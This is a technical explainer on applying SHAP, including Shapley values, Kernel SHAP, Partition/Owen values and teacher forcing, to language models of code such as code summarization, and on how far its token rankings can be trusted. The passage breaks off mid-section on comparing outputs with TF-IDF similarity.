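# Using SHAP to explain black-box language models of code, and how far its token rankings can be trusted

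## What does it mean to ask which code tokens a language model used?

SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. It works by hiding parts of the input, running the model again and recording how the output changes. Because this requires no knowledge of the model's internals, researchers have used SHAP to study how language models handle code, including proprietary models that outsiders can only query. The result is a ranking of the pieces of a program by how much they mattered. How far to trust the ranking depends on what "mattered" means, and people who use these scores can mean quite different things by it.

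### Code as a language model receives it

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Repeatedly choosing a likely piece and appending it produces sentences, or programs if the training data contained enough of them. Meta trained Code Llama specifically for code, while OpenAI's GPT-4 is a general model that also handles code.

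Research on what such models rely on has concentrated on two tasks, and one short Java method will do to illustrate both:

```java
public boolean isEven(int number) {
    return number % 2 == 0;
}
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, so the method returns true when dividing the number by 2 leaves no remainder. In code summarization, the model receives the method and writes a short description, such as "Checks whether a number is even." In code generation, it receives the description and writes the method. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines which words of a task description models rely on when they generate code. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of a Java method models rely on when they summarize it.

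Before the model reads any code, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the pieces that the model reads or writes as single units. The tokenizer makes these cuts based on how often character sequences appear in a large body of text, so the model doesn't receive `isEven` as a Java name. It might receive `is` and `Even`, or pieces that don't match whole words. A Java compiler cuts the same line by the rules of Java. Its parser builds an abstract syntax tree (AST), a diagram of the program's grammatical structure. The units at the ends of the branches are called AST tokens, such as the name `isEven`, the operator `%` and the literal `2`.

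A model's tokenizer and a compiler can split the same code very differently. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) point out in *TokDrift* that a compiler splits `x+1` into three units regardless of spacing. In one of their examples, adding a space after the dot in `.factorial` changed the model's tokens from `.factor` and `ial` to a dot and a whole word, and the model's incorrect translation of the program into another language became correct. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine models they tested, changes to spacing and letter case that preserved the program's behavior flipped the answer between correct and incorrect in about 6% of the cases they altered.

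SHAP scores each model token, but a programmer wants to rank names and operators, which can span several tokens. Suppose `is` scores 0.1, `Even` scores 0.5 and the literal `2` scores 0.4. Averaging the first two scores gives `isEven` 0.3 and ranks it below `2`, while adding them gives it 0.6 and ranks it above. Li and colleagues averaged token scores in their summarization study, but nothing in the model makes that the right choice. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, prefer larger units, such as a method signature or a block of code, reasoning that developers do not think one token at a time.

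### Ways of scoring a token, and the access they need

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The terminology is inconsistent. For example, Kou and colleagues call these scores "model attention" even when they compute them without using the network component that engineers call attention. Many researchers nevertheless looked at that component first to find out which tokens a model used.

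Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks built from a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. For every token position, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point and uses them to mix information from those tokens. In symbols, the head's result at position $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector of numbers that represents token $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. It is tempting to read the weights as the answer. If the model is about to write "even" and a head puts a weight of 0.9 on `%`, then surely `%` is what the model used?

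Attention weights are hard to turn into a single token score because a model has so many heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 weights for each pair of tokens, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that heads often concentrate on different parts of a text. If one head puts 0.9 on `%` and the rest put nothing there, the maximum over heads is 0.9 and the average is below 0.001, so the score depends on how one combines the weights. *Follow-up Attention* (2022), which compares a code model with developers, tries both the average and the maximum. *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* (2022) analyzes six layers separately instead of combining them. Kou and colleagues found that some researchers used only the first layer and others summed over every layer, and concluded that the field had no agreed procedure. They compared twelve ways of scoring tokens,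 six of them based on attention weights.

Agreeing on a formula would not settle which tokens the model used either, because a large attention weight can fall on a token that contributes almost nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention falls on a marker for the beginning of the text, which has no useful content. In a head they examined in Google's Gemma 7B, the marker's vector $v_j$ was smaller than any other token's, so a heavy weight on it added very little to the weighted sum. They interpret this as the head attending to the marker when it has no operation to perform.

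Another approach uses gradients. Let $f$ be the probability that the model gives to the word "even" in its summary, and let $x_i$ be the vector for one input token. The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how sensitive that probability is to a small change in the token's vector, and software can compute it for all the tokens at once by working backward through the network. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) uses gradient-based scores partly because attention alone often fails to capture what a model does. But a programmer can only replace `isEven` with another name, not change it by a tiny amount, so a plain gradient describes a change that nobody could make to the actual program.

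Perturbation methods change the code in ways a person could. For example, one can replace `isEven` with a placeholder, run the model again, and compare the new summary with the old one. SHAP is a perturbation method that hides many different combinations of tokens and averages the effects according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

The access a model's owner allows often determines which of these families a researcher can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access opens up the rest of the system, including the weights, internal activations and gradients. Attention weights and gradients both come from inside the network, so a researcher can't get them from a proprietary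 model unless the owner makes an exception. Perturbation works with black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places any service that reveals log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, in a grey area between the two. Access to log-probabilities matters a good deal for SHAP because a probability is much easier to compare across runs than a sentence.

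Casper and colleagues write that with black-box access, the only way to attribute a decision to parts of the input is to change inputs and watch outputs. They say the resulting explanations are frequently misleading.

### What "focus" can mean

The claim that a model "focused on" the name `isEven` could mean three things. It could mean that the summary depends on the name, so that changing the name changes the summary. It could describe what happens inside the network while it produces the summary. Or it could mean that the model's focus matches where a programmer would have looked. One of these claims can be true while another is false, even for a method as small as `isEven`.

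Dependence is the only sense of "used" that an outsider can test by experiment, but the result can vary with what replaces the original tokens. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed identifiers without changing what the programs did, then had models choose which of two descriptions fitted the code. GPT-4o-mini, by now an old OpenAI model, chose correctly 98.98% of the time with the original names. It scored the same with neutral placeholders such as `func0`, but fell to 76.11% with names borrowed from the program that the wrong description belonged to.

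The model's choice therefore depended strongly on the names when the alternative was misleading ones, but not when the alternative was uninformative ones. The same could easily happen with `isEven`. If we rename the method `func0`, a decent model can still work out what `number % 2 == 0` does, but if we rename it `isPrime`, the summary may well describe a test for prime numbers. A claim that the output depends on a token is incomplete unless it specifies what replaces the token.

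It needs the task as well. When Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable that the surrounding code already determined, renaming the variable moved accuracy by about three percentage points at most, and not consistently in one direction. For summaries, names counted for much more. Replacing a single function name left an average word-overlap score against human-written summaries of 16.78, compared with 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) likewise traces part of the models' success to words that the code and the reference description share, mostly through informative function names. With `isEven` it is easy to see why, since the one word that the summary cannot do without is sitting in the name. (A score that counts shared words will also reward a model for copying that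 word, whether or not it worked out anything from the body.)

None of this shows what the network does internally, as Shen and colleagues say of their own results. A network could infer evenness from both the remainder test and the name `isEven`, with either one enough to produce the word "even". Hiding the name would then leave the summary unchanged. An experimenter would correctly conclude that the output did not depend on `isEven` in that test, even though the network had processed the name when it was visible. The start-of-text marker is the opposite case, because it receives a lot of attention but carries very little content.

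Li and colleagues used an eye tracker to record how often and how long programmers looked at each AST token, while Kou and colleagues had programmers mark the words they considered essential in a task description. These measures can differ, because researchers treat long looks as a sign of mental effort, and effort need not track importance. Someone who reads the example method may take in `isEven` at a glance, guess the summary from it, and then spend most of the time checking that `number % 2 == 0` matches the name. Ranking tokens by looking time would then put the body first, even if every word of the summary came from the name.

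### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can look sensible and still describe a model wrongly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore argue for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Token scores don't give a full account of a model's reasoning, so they are faithful to the extent that they correctly describe what its output depends on.

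Suppose a model summarizes the example method by copying "even" from its name, and would write the same summary whatever the body contained. Scores that put nearly all the weight on `isEven` would describe this model correctly, and scores that put nearly all of it on `number % 2 == 0` would be wrong. Many programmers would still prefer the second set, because the body is what makes the method a test for even numbers. The second set would probably also match the eye-tracking record more closely.

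Agreement with people therefore tests only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They give the same warning about studies that measure whether explanations help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would be drawn to the nicer-looking explanations, trust the model when it was right and do better at their task, even though every highlight would be false as a statement about what the model relied on.

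By the same logic, scores can be correct even if people dislike them. If a model copies names, a correct ranking of its inputs should differ from the ranking of a programmer who reads function bodies, and that difference isn't evidence for or against the method that produced the model's ranking.

Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. A common one is to delete the highest-scoring tokens and check whether the output changes. Such tests are indirect and rest on assumptions, for instance that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests may capture different aspects of it and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would find a strictly faithful method.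 They proposed looking for degrees of faithfulness, which may be high for one model, task or kind of input and low for another.

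## How does SHAP divide an output among the input tokens?

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a gain among the players who jointly produce it in a game. When researchers apply it to a model, the players are parts of the input, called features. The gain is the difference between the model's output with every feature visible and its output with every feature hidden.

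To measure that gain, a researcher needs a value function, written $v$, which gives a number to the model's behavior when only a chosen subset of the features is visible. Take three features of the `isEven` method: the name N (`isEven`), the return expression R (`number % 2 == 0`) and the return type T (`boolean`). Let $v$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how close the model's summary of the partly hidden method comes to its summary of the whole method. (Turning a sentence into such a number is a problem of its own.) Suppose the model behaves like this:

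| Visible | none | N | R | T | N, R | N, T | R, T | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The model's output is 0.7 given the name alone and 0.5 given the return expression alone, but 0.9 given both, rather than their sum of 1.2. Both features indicate that the method is about even numbers, so 0.3 of their contributions overlaps. Any scoring rule has to specify how much of that 0.3 to credit to each. The type adds 0.1 regardless of which other features are visible.

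### Averaging over every order

Shapley's rule reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change it causes on arrival. The name earns 0.7 if it arrives first but only 0.4 if the return expression is already there. Since no order has a better claim than any other, the rule goes through all of them and takes the average. Three features have six orders:

| Order of arrival | N adds | R adds | T adds |
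|---|---|---|---|
| N, R, T | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| N, T, R | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| R, N, T | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R, T, N | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| T, N, R | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| T, R, N | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.35** | **0.10** |

The averages in the bottom row are the Shapley values. Written as a formula, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

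$F$ is the set of all features, and $|F|$ is the number of features. $S$ stands for each subset of $F$ that leaves out $i$, including the empty one, and the square bracket is the change in $v$ when $i$ is added to $S$. The exclamation marks are factorials, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ orders, the features after $i$ in $(|F|-|S|-1)!$ orders, and all the features in $|F|!$ orders.

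For the name, the empty set gets a weight of 1/3, {R} and {T} get 1/6 each, and {R, T} gets 1/3. The weighted sum is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4) = 0.55$, as in the table.

Leave-one-out scoring takes much less computation than Shapley values. It starts from the full input and removes one feature at a time. Removing the name lowers $v$ from 1.0 to 0.6, so the name scores 0.4. The return expression scores 0.2 and the type 0.1. These scores add up to 0.7 rather than the model's full 1.0 because they leave out the 0.3 overlap between the name and the return expression. When either is removed, the other still supplies the shared information, so neither score includes it. The Shapley value gives each of them half of the overlap.

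If either the name or the return expression is enough for a perfect summary, both leave-one-out scores are 0, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Leave-one-out can also assign too much credit. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an example with two features that score 0 separately and 1 together. Removing either one reduces the score to 0, so leave-one-out gives each feature a credit of 1, which adds up to twice the combined score.

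Leave-one-out still gives the right answer for a programmer who wants to know what happens to the summary of this method when the name is removed. The drop is 0.4, and the Shapley value of 0.55 doesn't help her. No experiment on these features would show the name contributing 0.55, because it always adds either 0.7 or 0.4. A Shapley value is an average over many inputs, most of them with much of the code missing.

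### The properties, and what Lundberg and Lee added

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between $v$ with everything visible and $v$ with everything hidden.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never makes any difference gets zero.
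- Additivity: if one adds two value functions together, each feature's new score is the sum of its two old ones.

Chen and Guo (2026) give a real example of efficiency in *Shapley in Context*. They used FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text, and put its ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. A sentence about strong earnings scored about 0.94, and a neutral comparison sentence scored about −0.04. The word "strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which add up to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' scores. Efficiency requires a value function that always returns the same number for the same subset. Naudot and colleagues show that the sum can be wrong when the model's answers vary from run to run.

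Additivity is useful for language models. The log-probability of a whole summary is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one can compute the scores for each output token separately and add them to get the scores for the summary. Chen and Guo use the same property for comparisons, where the score for choosing one answer over another is the difference between the two answers' scores.

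Researchers were already using Shapley values to explain models before SHAP existed. What Lundberg and Lee (2017) did in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* was to connect them to a wider family of methods. They observed that six existing methods all approximate the model with the same kind of simple formula:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if absent, $M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_0$ is the output when all features are absent. The family includes LIME, which fits such a formula to the model's outputs on altered inputs, and DeepLIFT, which works backward through a neural network.

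Lundberg and Lee then required that the formula match the model's output on the actual input, that absent features score zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset of the other features. Building on earlier results in game theory, they proved that only the Shapley values meet all three requirements. They also introduced Kernel SHAP, a method for estimating those values.

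The proof holds only for a given way of hiding features. Lundberg and Lee define the value of a subset as the model's expected output given only the features in that subset. For a program, this would mean filling the hidden parts with many pieces of code that plausibly go with the visible parts, and averaging the results. By default, SHAP, the open-source library that Lundberg created, instead replaces hidden text with an ellipsis when the model is a language model from the Transformers library. Two researchers who hide tokens differently have different value functions, so each can compute the only correct set of Shapley values for their own $v$ and still disagree with the other about which token mattered most.

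Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP's scores with human intuition. In one test, a made-up sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the symptom added first raises the score by 5 and the other lowers it by 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, 1. (Leave-one-out would give −3 each.) Across this test and one other, the credit people assigned agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. These tests measured whether the scores seem plausible to people, using rules that anyone could understand from a short description. They are not evidence that SHAP describes a large language model correctly.

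### Too many subsets to try

The formula requires the value of every subset of the features. Three features have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and a method of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Even at a billion queries a second, evaluating all of these would take roughly $5 \times 10^{43}$ years, so every SHAP score for a realistic piece of code is an estimate.

Permutation sampling estimates the average from a random sample of the orders. It hides every token, reveals them one by one in a random order, and credits each token with the change in output it causes. It then repeats this with new orders and averages each token's credits. One pass over 200 tokens takes 201 queries and gives one sample of each token's contribution. The changes within a pass always add up to the difference between the output with every token revealed and the output with every token hidden,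 so the estimate satisfies efficiency even when the individual credits are inaccurate.

The size of the error depends on which orders are drawn. In the example, drawing N, R, T and N, T, R would give the name a value of 0.7, well above its true value of 0.55. Drawing N, R, T and its reverse, T, R, N, would give all three values exactly. The older sampling method that Lundberg and Lee compare with their own estimates each feature separately, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

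Kernel SHAP turns the problem into one of fitting a line. It draws a number of subsets, queries the model on each of them, and then looks for the scores $\phi_i$ that make the additive formula match the results as closely as possible. The trick is in how much each subset counts. For a subset $S$ of $M$ features, the weight is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{M}{|S|}$ is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. In practice, this means that the fit has to match both of them exactly, and the scores must add up to the difference. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and all subsets included, ordinary weighted least squares returns the Shapley values. LIME fits the same kind of formula with weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb, so in general it returns something else.

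With three features, the six remaining subsets all get the same weight of 1/3. The best fit under the two constraints is 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the same as before. This fit predicts 0.55 for the name alone, where the true value is 0.7, and it is also 0.15 too low for {R}, {N, T} and {R, T}. It is correct only for {T} and {N, R}. One number per feature can't represent the overlap between the name and the return expression, and more queries won't change that.

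For longer inputs, the weights are largest for subsets with almost all tokens hidden or almost all visible. With 200 tokens, the subsets with one visible token together carry about 50 times as much weight as the subsets with 100 visible tokens, and so do the subsets with one hidden token. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than the older sampling method to reach similar accuracy. Those tests used decision trees (small models that work through a series of yes-or-no questions) with 10 and 100 input features, not language models.

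Naudot and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the input, while keeping everything outside the window visible. A window of one feature gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the input gives the full Shapley values. For window sizes in between, the scores need not add up to the total, and two features with identical effects can get different scores. This approach seems poorly suited to code, where a method's name and its return statement can be far apart. If they never share a window, neither score includes their overlapping effect.

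### The Partition explainer

Someone who gives the shap library a text model and its tokenizer, without naming an algorithm, gets neither permutation sampling nor Kernel SHAP. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, a demonstration in the library's documentation, does exactly this, and the library runs its Partition explainer. This algorithm arranges the tokens in a tree, with single tokens at the bottom, pairs and phrases above them and the whole text at the top, and hands credit down the branches. According to the source code of SHAP, it works as follows:

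1. Query the model with everything hidden and with everything visible. The difference is the credit for the whole text.
2. Split the text into the two groups just below the top of the tree, and query the model with only the left group visible and then with only the right group visible.
3. Credit each group with the average of two changes, one from revealing it while the other group is hidden and one from revealing it while the other group is visible.
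4. Split each of these groups in the same way, under both conditions, and continue down the tree until only single tokens remain or the budget of queries runs out.

Suppose the tree for `isEven` puts the type and the name in one group and the return expression in the other. Revealing the type and the name adds 0.8 if the return expression is hidden and 0.5 if it is visible, so the group gets the average, 0.65. The return expression gets 0.35, the average of 0.5 and 0.2. Splitting the group then gives the name 0.55 and the type 0.10.

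These happen to equal the Shapley values, but in general they won't. SHAP's documentation describes the results as Owen values, after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who extended Shapley's rule to players already in groups. An Owen value is also an average over orders, but it leaves out every order in which an outsider arrives between two members of a group. Grouping the type and the name excludes the orders T, R, N and N, R, T, which leaves four of the six.

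The restriction changes nothing in this example because only two features overlap. But if a comment, the name and the return expression each revealed that the method is about even numbers, and any one of them were enough for a perfect summary, the three would be interchangeable and each would have a Shapley value of 1/3. If the tree grouped the comment with the name, the return expression would come first in half of the orders the tree allows and score 0.5, while the other two would score 0.25 each. If the tree grouped the name with the return expression instead, the comment would score 0.5. The top-ranked feature would therefore depend on the tree, even with the same model and value function.

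The main reason to accept this grouping is speed. With a balanced tree, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with every token. A rough count in the library's code is $M(M-1)$ queries for $M$ tokens, or 39,800 for 200 tokens. When the tokens in a group belong together, like the pieces of one identifier, it also makes sense to treat them as one player first and divide their credit afterward.

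Even 39,800 queries is a lot, though, and the default budget in that code is 500. The first split takes 2 queries, and the next four levels take 8, 32, 128 and 512. If the algorithm finished each level before starting the next, 500 queries would cover four levels and part of the fifth. Four levels leave 16 groups of about 12 tokens each. In practice, the algorithm splits the groups with the largest effects first, so some groups end up smaller and others much larger. When the budget runs out, the library divides each remaining group's credit equally among its tokens.

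Token scores can look more detailed than they are. The Chinese debugging notes *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* run the library on a model that judges whether a text is positive, using the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The words "great" and "movie" both score 3.89, although only "great" is praise. All six tokens from "if" to the final period score −0.17, including "no" and "you". These ties come from dividing a group's score equally among its tokens, so they don't show whether the model treated the words alike. Likewise, in a Java method, a parenthesis that shares a group with an informative name could outrank the whole return expression.

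### A tree for English sentences

By default, the tree comes from the library's text masker, the component that splits the input into tokens and hides them. The Chinese notes describe how versions 0.39 and 0.40 build it. Each token starts as its own group. A function scores possible merges, and the library joins the highest-scoring pair, repeating until one group remains. According to a comment in the code, the aim is to form token clusters "that align with sentence structure".

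In the movie sentence, the library first forms "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no". It then builds these into two clauses, attaches the exclamation mark to the end of the first and the period to the end of the second, and finally joins the clauses. It groups the punctuation sensibly here, but its word groups are cruder, since grammatically "no" should be joined with "taste" before "have".

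So the merging assumes English punctuation, and it can go wrong even in English. The library's demonstration explains a summary of a news story about Welsh rugby that mentions "£1.3m" and "£3.3m". The merging splits both amounts after the decimal point. One group ends in "£3." and the next begins with "3m should be spent", as if the point had ended a sentence.

In Java, a period usually connects an object to one of its methods, as in `list.size()`. If the library treats it like the one in "£3.3m", then `list.` ends one group and `size()` begins the next, and the two may not be joined until near the top of the tree. In English, an exclamation mark belongs with the words before it, but in `if (!isEven(n))` it means "not" and applies to what follows, so a tree that groups it with `if (` separates it from the expression it negates.

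How often this happens depends on the model's tokenizer. If the tokenizer fuses the period with the letters that follow, as in the `.factor` token from *TokDrift*, the merging function may not find a separate period. Two models could therefore get different trees, and so different scores, for the same line of Java, even if both models rely on the same parts of it.

A tree designed for sentences doesn't suit the `isEven` method, which contains no periods or exclamation marks. Java's parser treats `number % 2` as one unit in the comparison with `0`. English sentence structure gives no reason to prefer that grouping to one that starts with `2 ==`, or to end a group at a semicolon or closing brace, where statements and blocks end.

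Researchers can avoid most of this. According to SHAP's documentation, a masker can supply its own clustering. For code, the abstract syntax tree is an obvious candidate because it already nests names inside expressions and expressions inside statements. The scores would still be Owen values, but the groups would be meaningful to a programmer. Researchers could also run permutation sampling or Kernel SHAP on fewer, larger features, such as the signatures and blocks that Vitale and colleagues prefer.

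A study should report at least the algorithm, the tree and the query budget along with its scores. Another library for explaining language models, ferret, labels its SHAP scores "Partition SHAP". If a paper reports only "SHAP values" from default settings, readers have to guess that the scores are Owen values, computed on a tree built for English, with some of the credit divided equally among neighboring tokens.

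## How can SHAP score a proprietary model that returns only text?

The Shapley formula uses only the value $v(S)$ of each subset of features, so black-box access is enough in principle. IBM's *API reference* for ICX360, a toolkit for explaining language models, gives SHAP as an example of a method that generally needs only the model's predict function, which maps inputs to outputs.

SHAP needs the difference between a model's output when part of the input is shown and its output when that part is hidden. This is easy to compute for a spam filter, whose output is already a number, but a model that summarizes code returns a sentence. For example, it might write "Checks whether a number is even" for the whole `isEven` method and "Returns true if the remainder is zero" with the name hidden, and there is no way to subtract one sentence from the other.

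The researcher therefore has to add a rule that turns each output into a number. IBM calls this rule a scalarizer and provides two kinds. One uses the probability of the original output given the altered input, and the other uses the similarity between the original output and the new one. Only the similarity kind works when a model returns only text.

### Teacher forcing on an open model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and read every probability it computes. To explain a summary, a researcher first has the model summarize the whole method. She then gives the model a partly hidden version of the method along with the original summary, and reads the probability the model assigns to each token of that summary, given the tokens before it. The model generates no new text in this second step, which is called teacher forcing after a training technique in which the correct earlier words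 come from a "teacher" rather than from the model's own output.

Let $x_S$ be the input with only the features in $S$ visible, and let $y_t$ be token number $t$ of the original summary. The probability is

$$p_t(S) = p\bigl(y_t \mid x_S,\; y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\bigr)$$

According to the documentation for the TeacherForcing class in SHAP, the library then converts each probability to log-odds:

$$v_t(S) = \ln \frac{p_t(S)}{1 - p_t(S)}$$

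Suppose the model gives the word "even" a probability of 0.9 when it reads the whole method. The odds are 9 to 1, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, which is 2.20. If hiding the method's name lowers the probability to 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. The name therefore contributes 2.20 in this comparison, and SHAP averages many such differences to get the name's score.

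Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they still register changes when a probability is close to 0 or 1. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40, although the probability grows by only 0.09. But changes among tiny probabilities count for just as much. Raising the probability of "even" from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.30 to a token's score, slightly more than the name added above, even though the model would almost certainly write some other word either way. Such tiny probabilities are likely when most of the code is missing, as it is in many of the inputs that SHAP tries.

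Each output token has its own value function, and therefore its own set of scores. Adding these sets gives scores for the sum of the tokens' log-odds, which isn't the log-odds of the whole summary. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.9, their log-odds add up to 4.39, but the two together have a probability of 0.81 and log-odds of 1.45. Log-probabilities are therefore the more natural choice for scoring the whole summary.

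The supplied words also affect the scores. In the summary "Returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd," the model has already read "even" in the supplied text when it predicts "odd", so it hardly needs the code. The `%` operator may then get almost no credit for "odd". That score correctly describes how the model predicts the last word, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the operator had little to do with the summary.

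Teacher forcing also works on sentences that the model never wrote. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* pairs the input "I know many people who are [target]" with the output "They love their vodka!", replacing [target] with various nationalities. The scores show how much each input token contributes to the likelihood of "vodka". A programmer could do the same with a wrong summary. If a model called `isEven` a test for prime numbers, she could check which tokens made "prime" more likely, and whether they also made "even" less likely.

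### A second model in place of the missing probabilities

A proprietary model is, from the library's point of view, just a function that takes text and returns text. SHAP accepts such a function, but it also requires a "similarity model", a second language model that the researcher can run herself. The documentation for the TeacherForcing class and for SHAP's TextGeneration class describes the following procedure:

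1. The proprietary model reads the whole input and writes an output. SHAP keeps this as the target.
2. SHAP hides part of the input and sends the rest to the proprietary model, which writes a new output.
3. The similarity model receives this new output as its own input. It never receives the code.
4. SHAP applies teacher forcing to the similarity model and records its log-odds for each token of the target.

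If $g$ is the proprietary model and $q$ is the similarity model, the value function is

$$v_t(S) = \ln \frac{q_t(S)}{1 - q_t(S)}, \qquad q_t(S) = q\bigl(y_t \mid g(x_S),\; y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\bigr)$$

This score measures how easily the similarity model could predict the old summary when given the new one. SHAP's documentation describes it as an approximation of the log-odds of the original output, but the probabilities come from a different model that was given a different text.

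This loses some information about the proprietary model. Suppose the model always writes the most likely word, and hiding the name lowers the probability of "even" from 0.95 to 0.6. The model still writes "even", so the similarity model receives the same sentence and the name gets no credit. A fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 could change the word and produce a large score.

Changing the similarity model could also change the ranking of the Java tokens, even if the proprietary model's output stayed the same. Suppose the new summary is "Checks whether a number is divisible by two." Given this summary, a similarity model that has learned what "even" means may assign that word a high probability. A weaker model that mostly copies words from its input may not, and hiding the same code token would then look far more damaging. Li and colleagues used the TeacherForcing class on GPT-4 in their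 study of code summarization, so this dependence applies to published results.

SHAP's demonstration with the Welsh rugby article shows how much difference the procedure can make. It explains the same summarization model twice, first directly and then as a function that returns only text. The summary begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies says", and the results for the word "New" are as follows:

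| | Direct teacher forcing | Through a similarity model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, whole article visible | −1.22 | −3.20 |
| Log-odds, whole article hidden | −6.11 | −6.39 |
| Share of credit for the sentence on Davies becoming chairman | 57% | 20% |
| Share of credit for a sentence on three players joining a French club | 0.3% | 10% |

The direct scores make sense, since Davies had just replaced someone and so was the "new" chairman. In the second run, the sentence about the three players scores higher than any other single piece of text, though it had almost no effect in the first. Even with nothing hidden, the log-odds are about 2 lower than the model's real ones, because the similarity model is given a one-sentence summary, while the original model was given an article.

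This example covers one word of one summary, so it doesn't show how often the two methods disagree. The model also summarizes English rather than code. The demonstration uses the summarization model as its own similarity model, which nobody could do with a proprietary model whose probabilities are unavailable. The masking doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the second run manually sets the mask to an ellipsis, which SHAP already uses by default for such models.

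### Comparing the outputs directly

One can also skip the second model's probabilities and measure how similar the two outputs are. A comparator is any rule for doing this. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, use one that a computer can calculate almost instantly. They delete some of the tokens in a prompt, let the model respond to what is left, and compare the response with its response to the full prompt. If $r(S)$ is the response to the subset $S$ and $F$ is the full set of tokens, then

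$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(\text{TF-IDF}(r(S)),\; \text{TF-IDF}(r(F))\bigr)$$

TF-IDF turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word. A word's number is larger if the word appears often in that text and smaller if it appears in many of the other texts. The cosine similarity between two texts' lists is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no words.

Word order and meaning play no part in this. Suppose the original summary is "Checks whether a number is even" and hiding some of the code leads to one of two new summaries. The table gives the cosine for plain word counts and for TF-IDF, the latter computed over these three sentences with the default settings of the scikit-learn library:

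| New summary | Same meaning? | Word counts | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns true if the integer is divisible by two | Yes | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Checks whether a number is odd | No | 0.83 | 0.68 |

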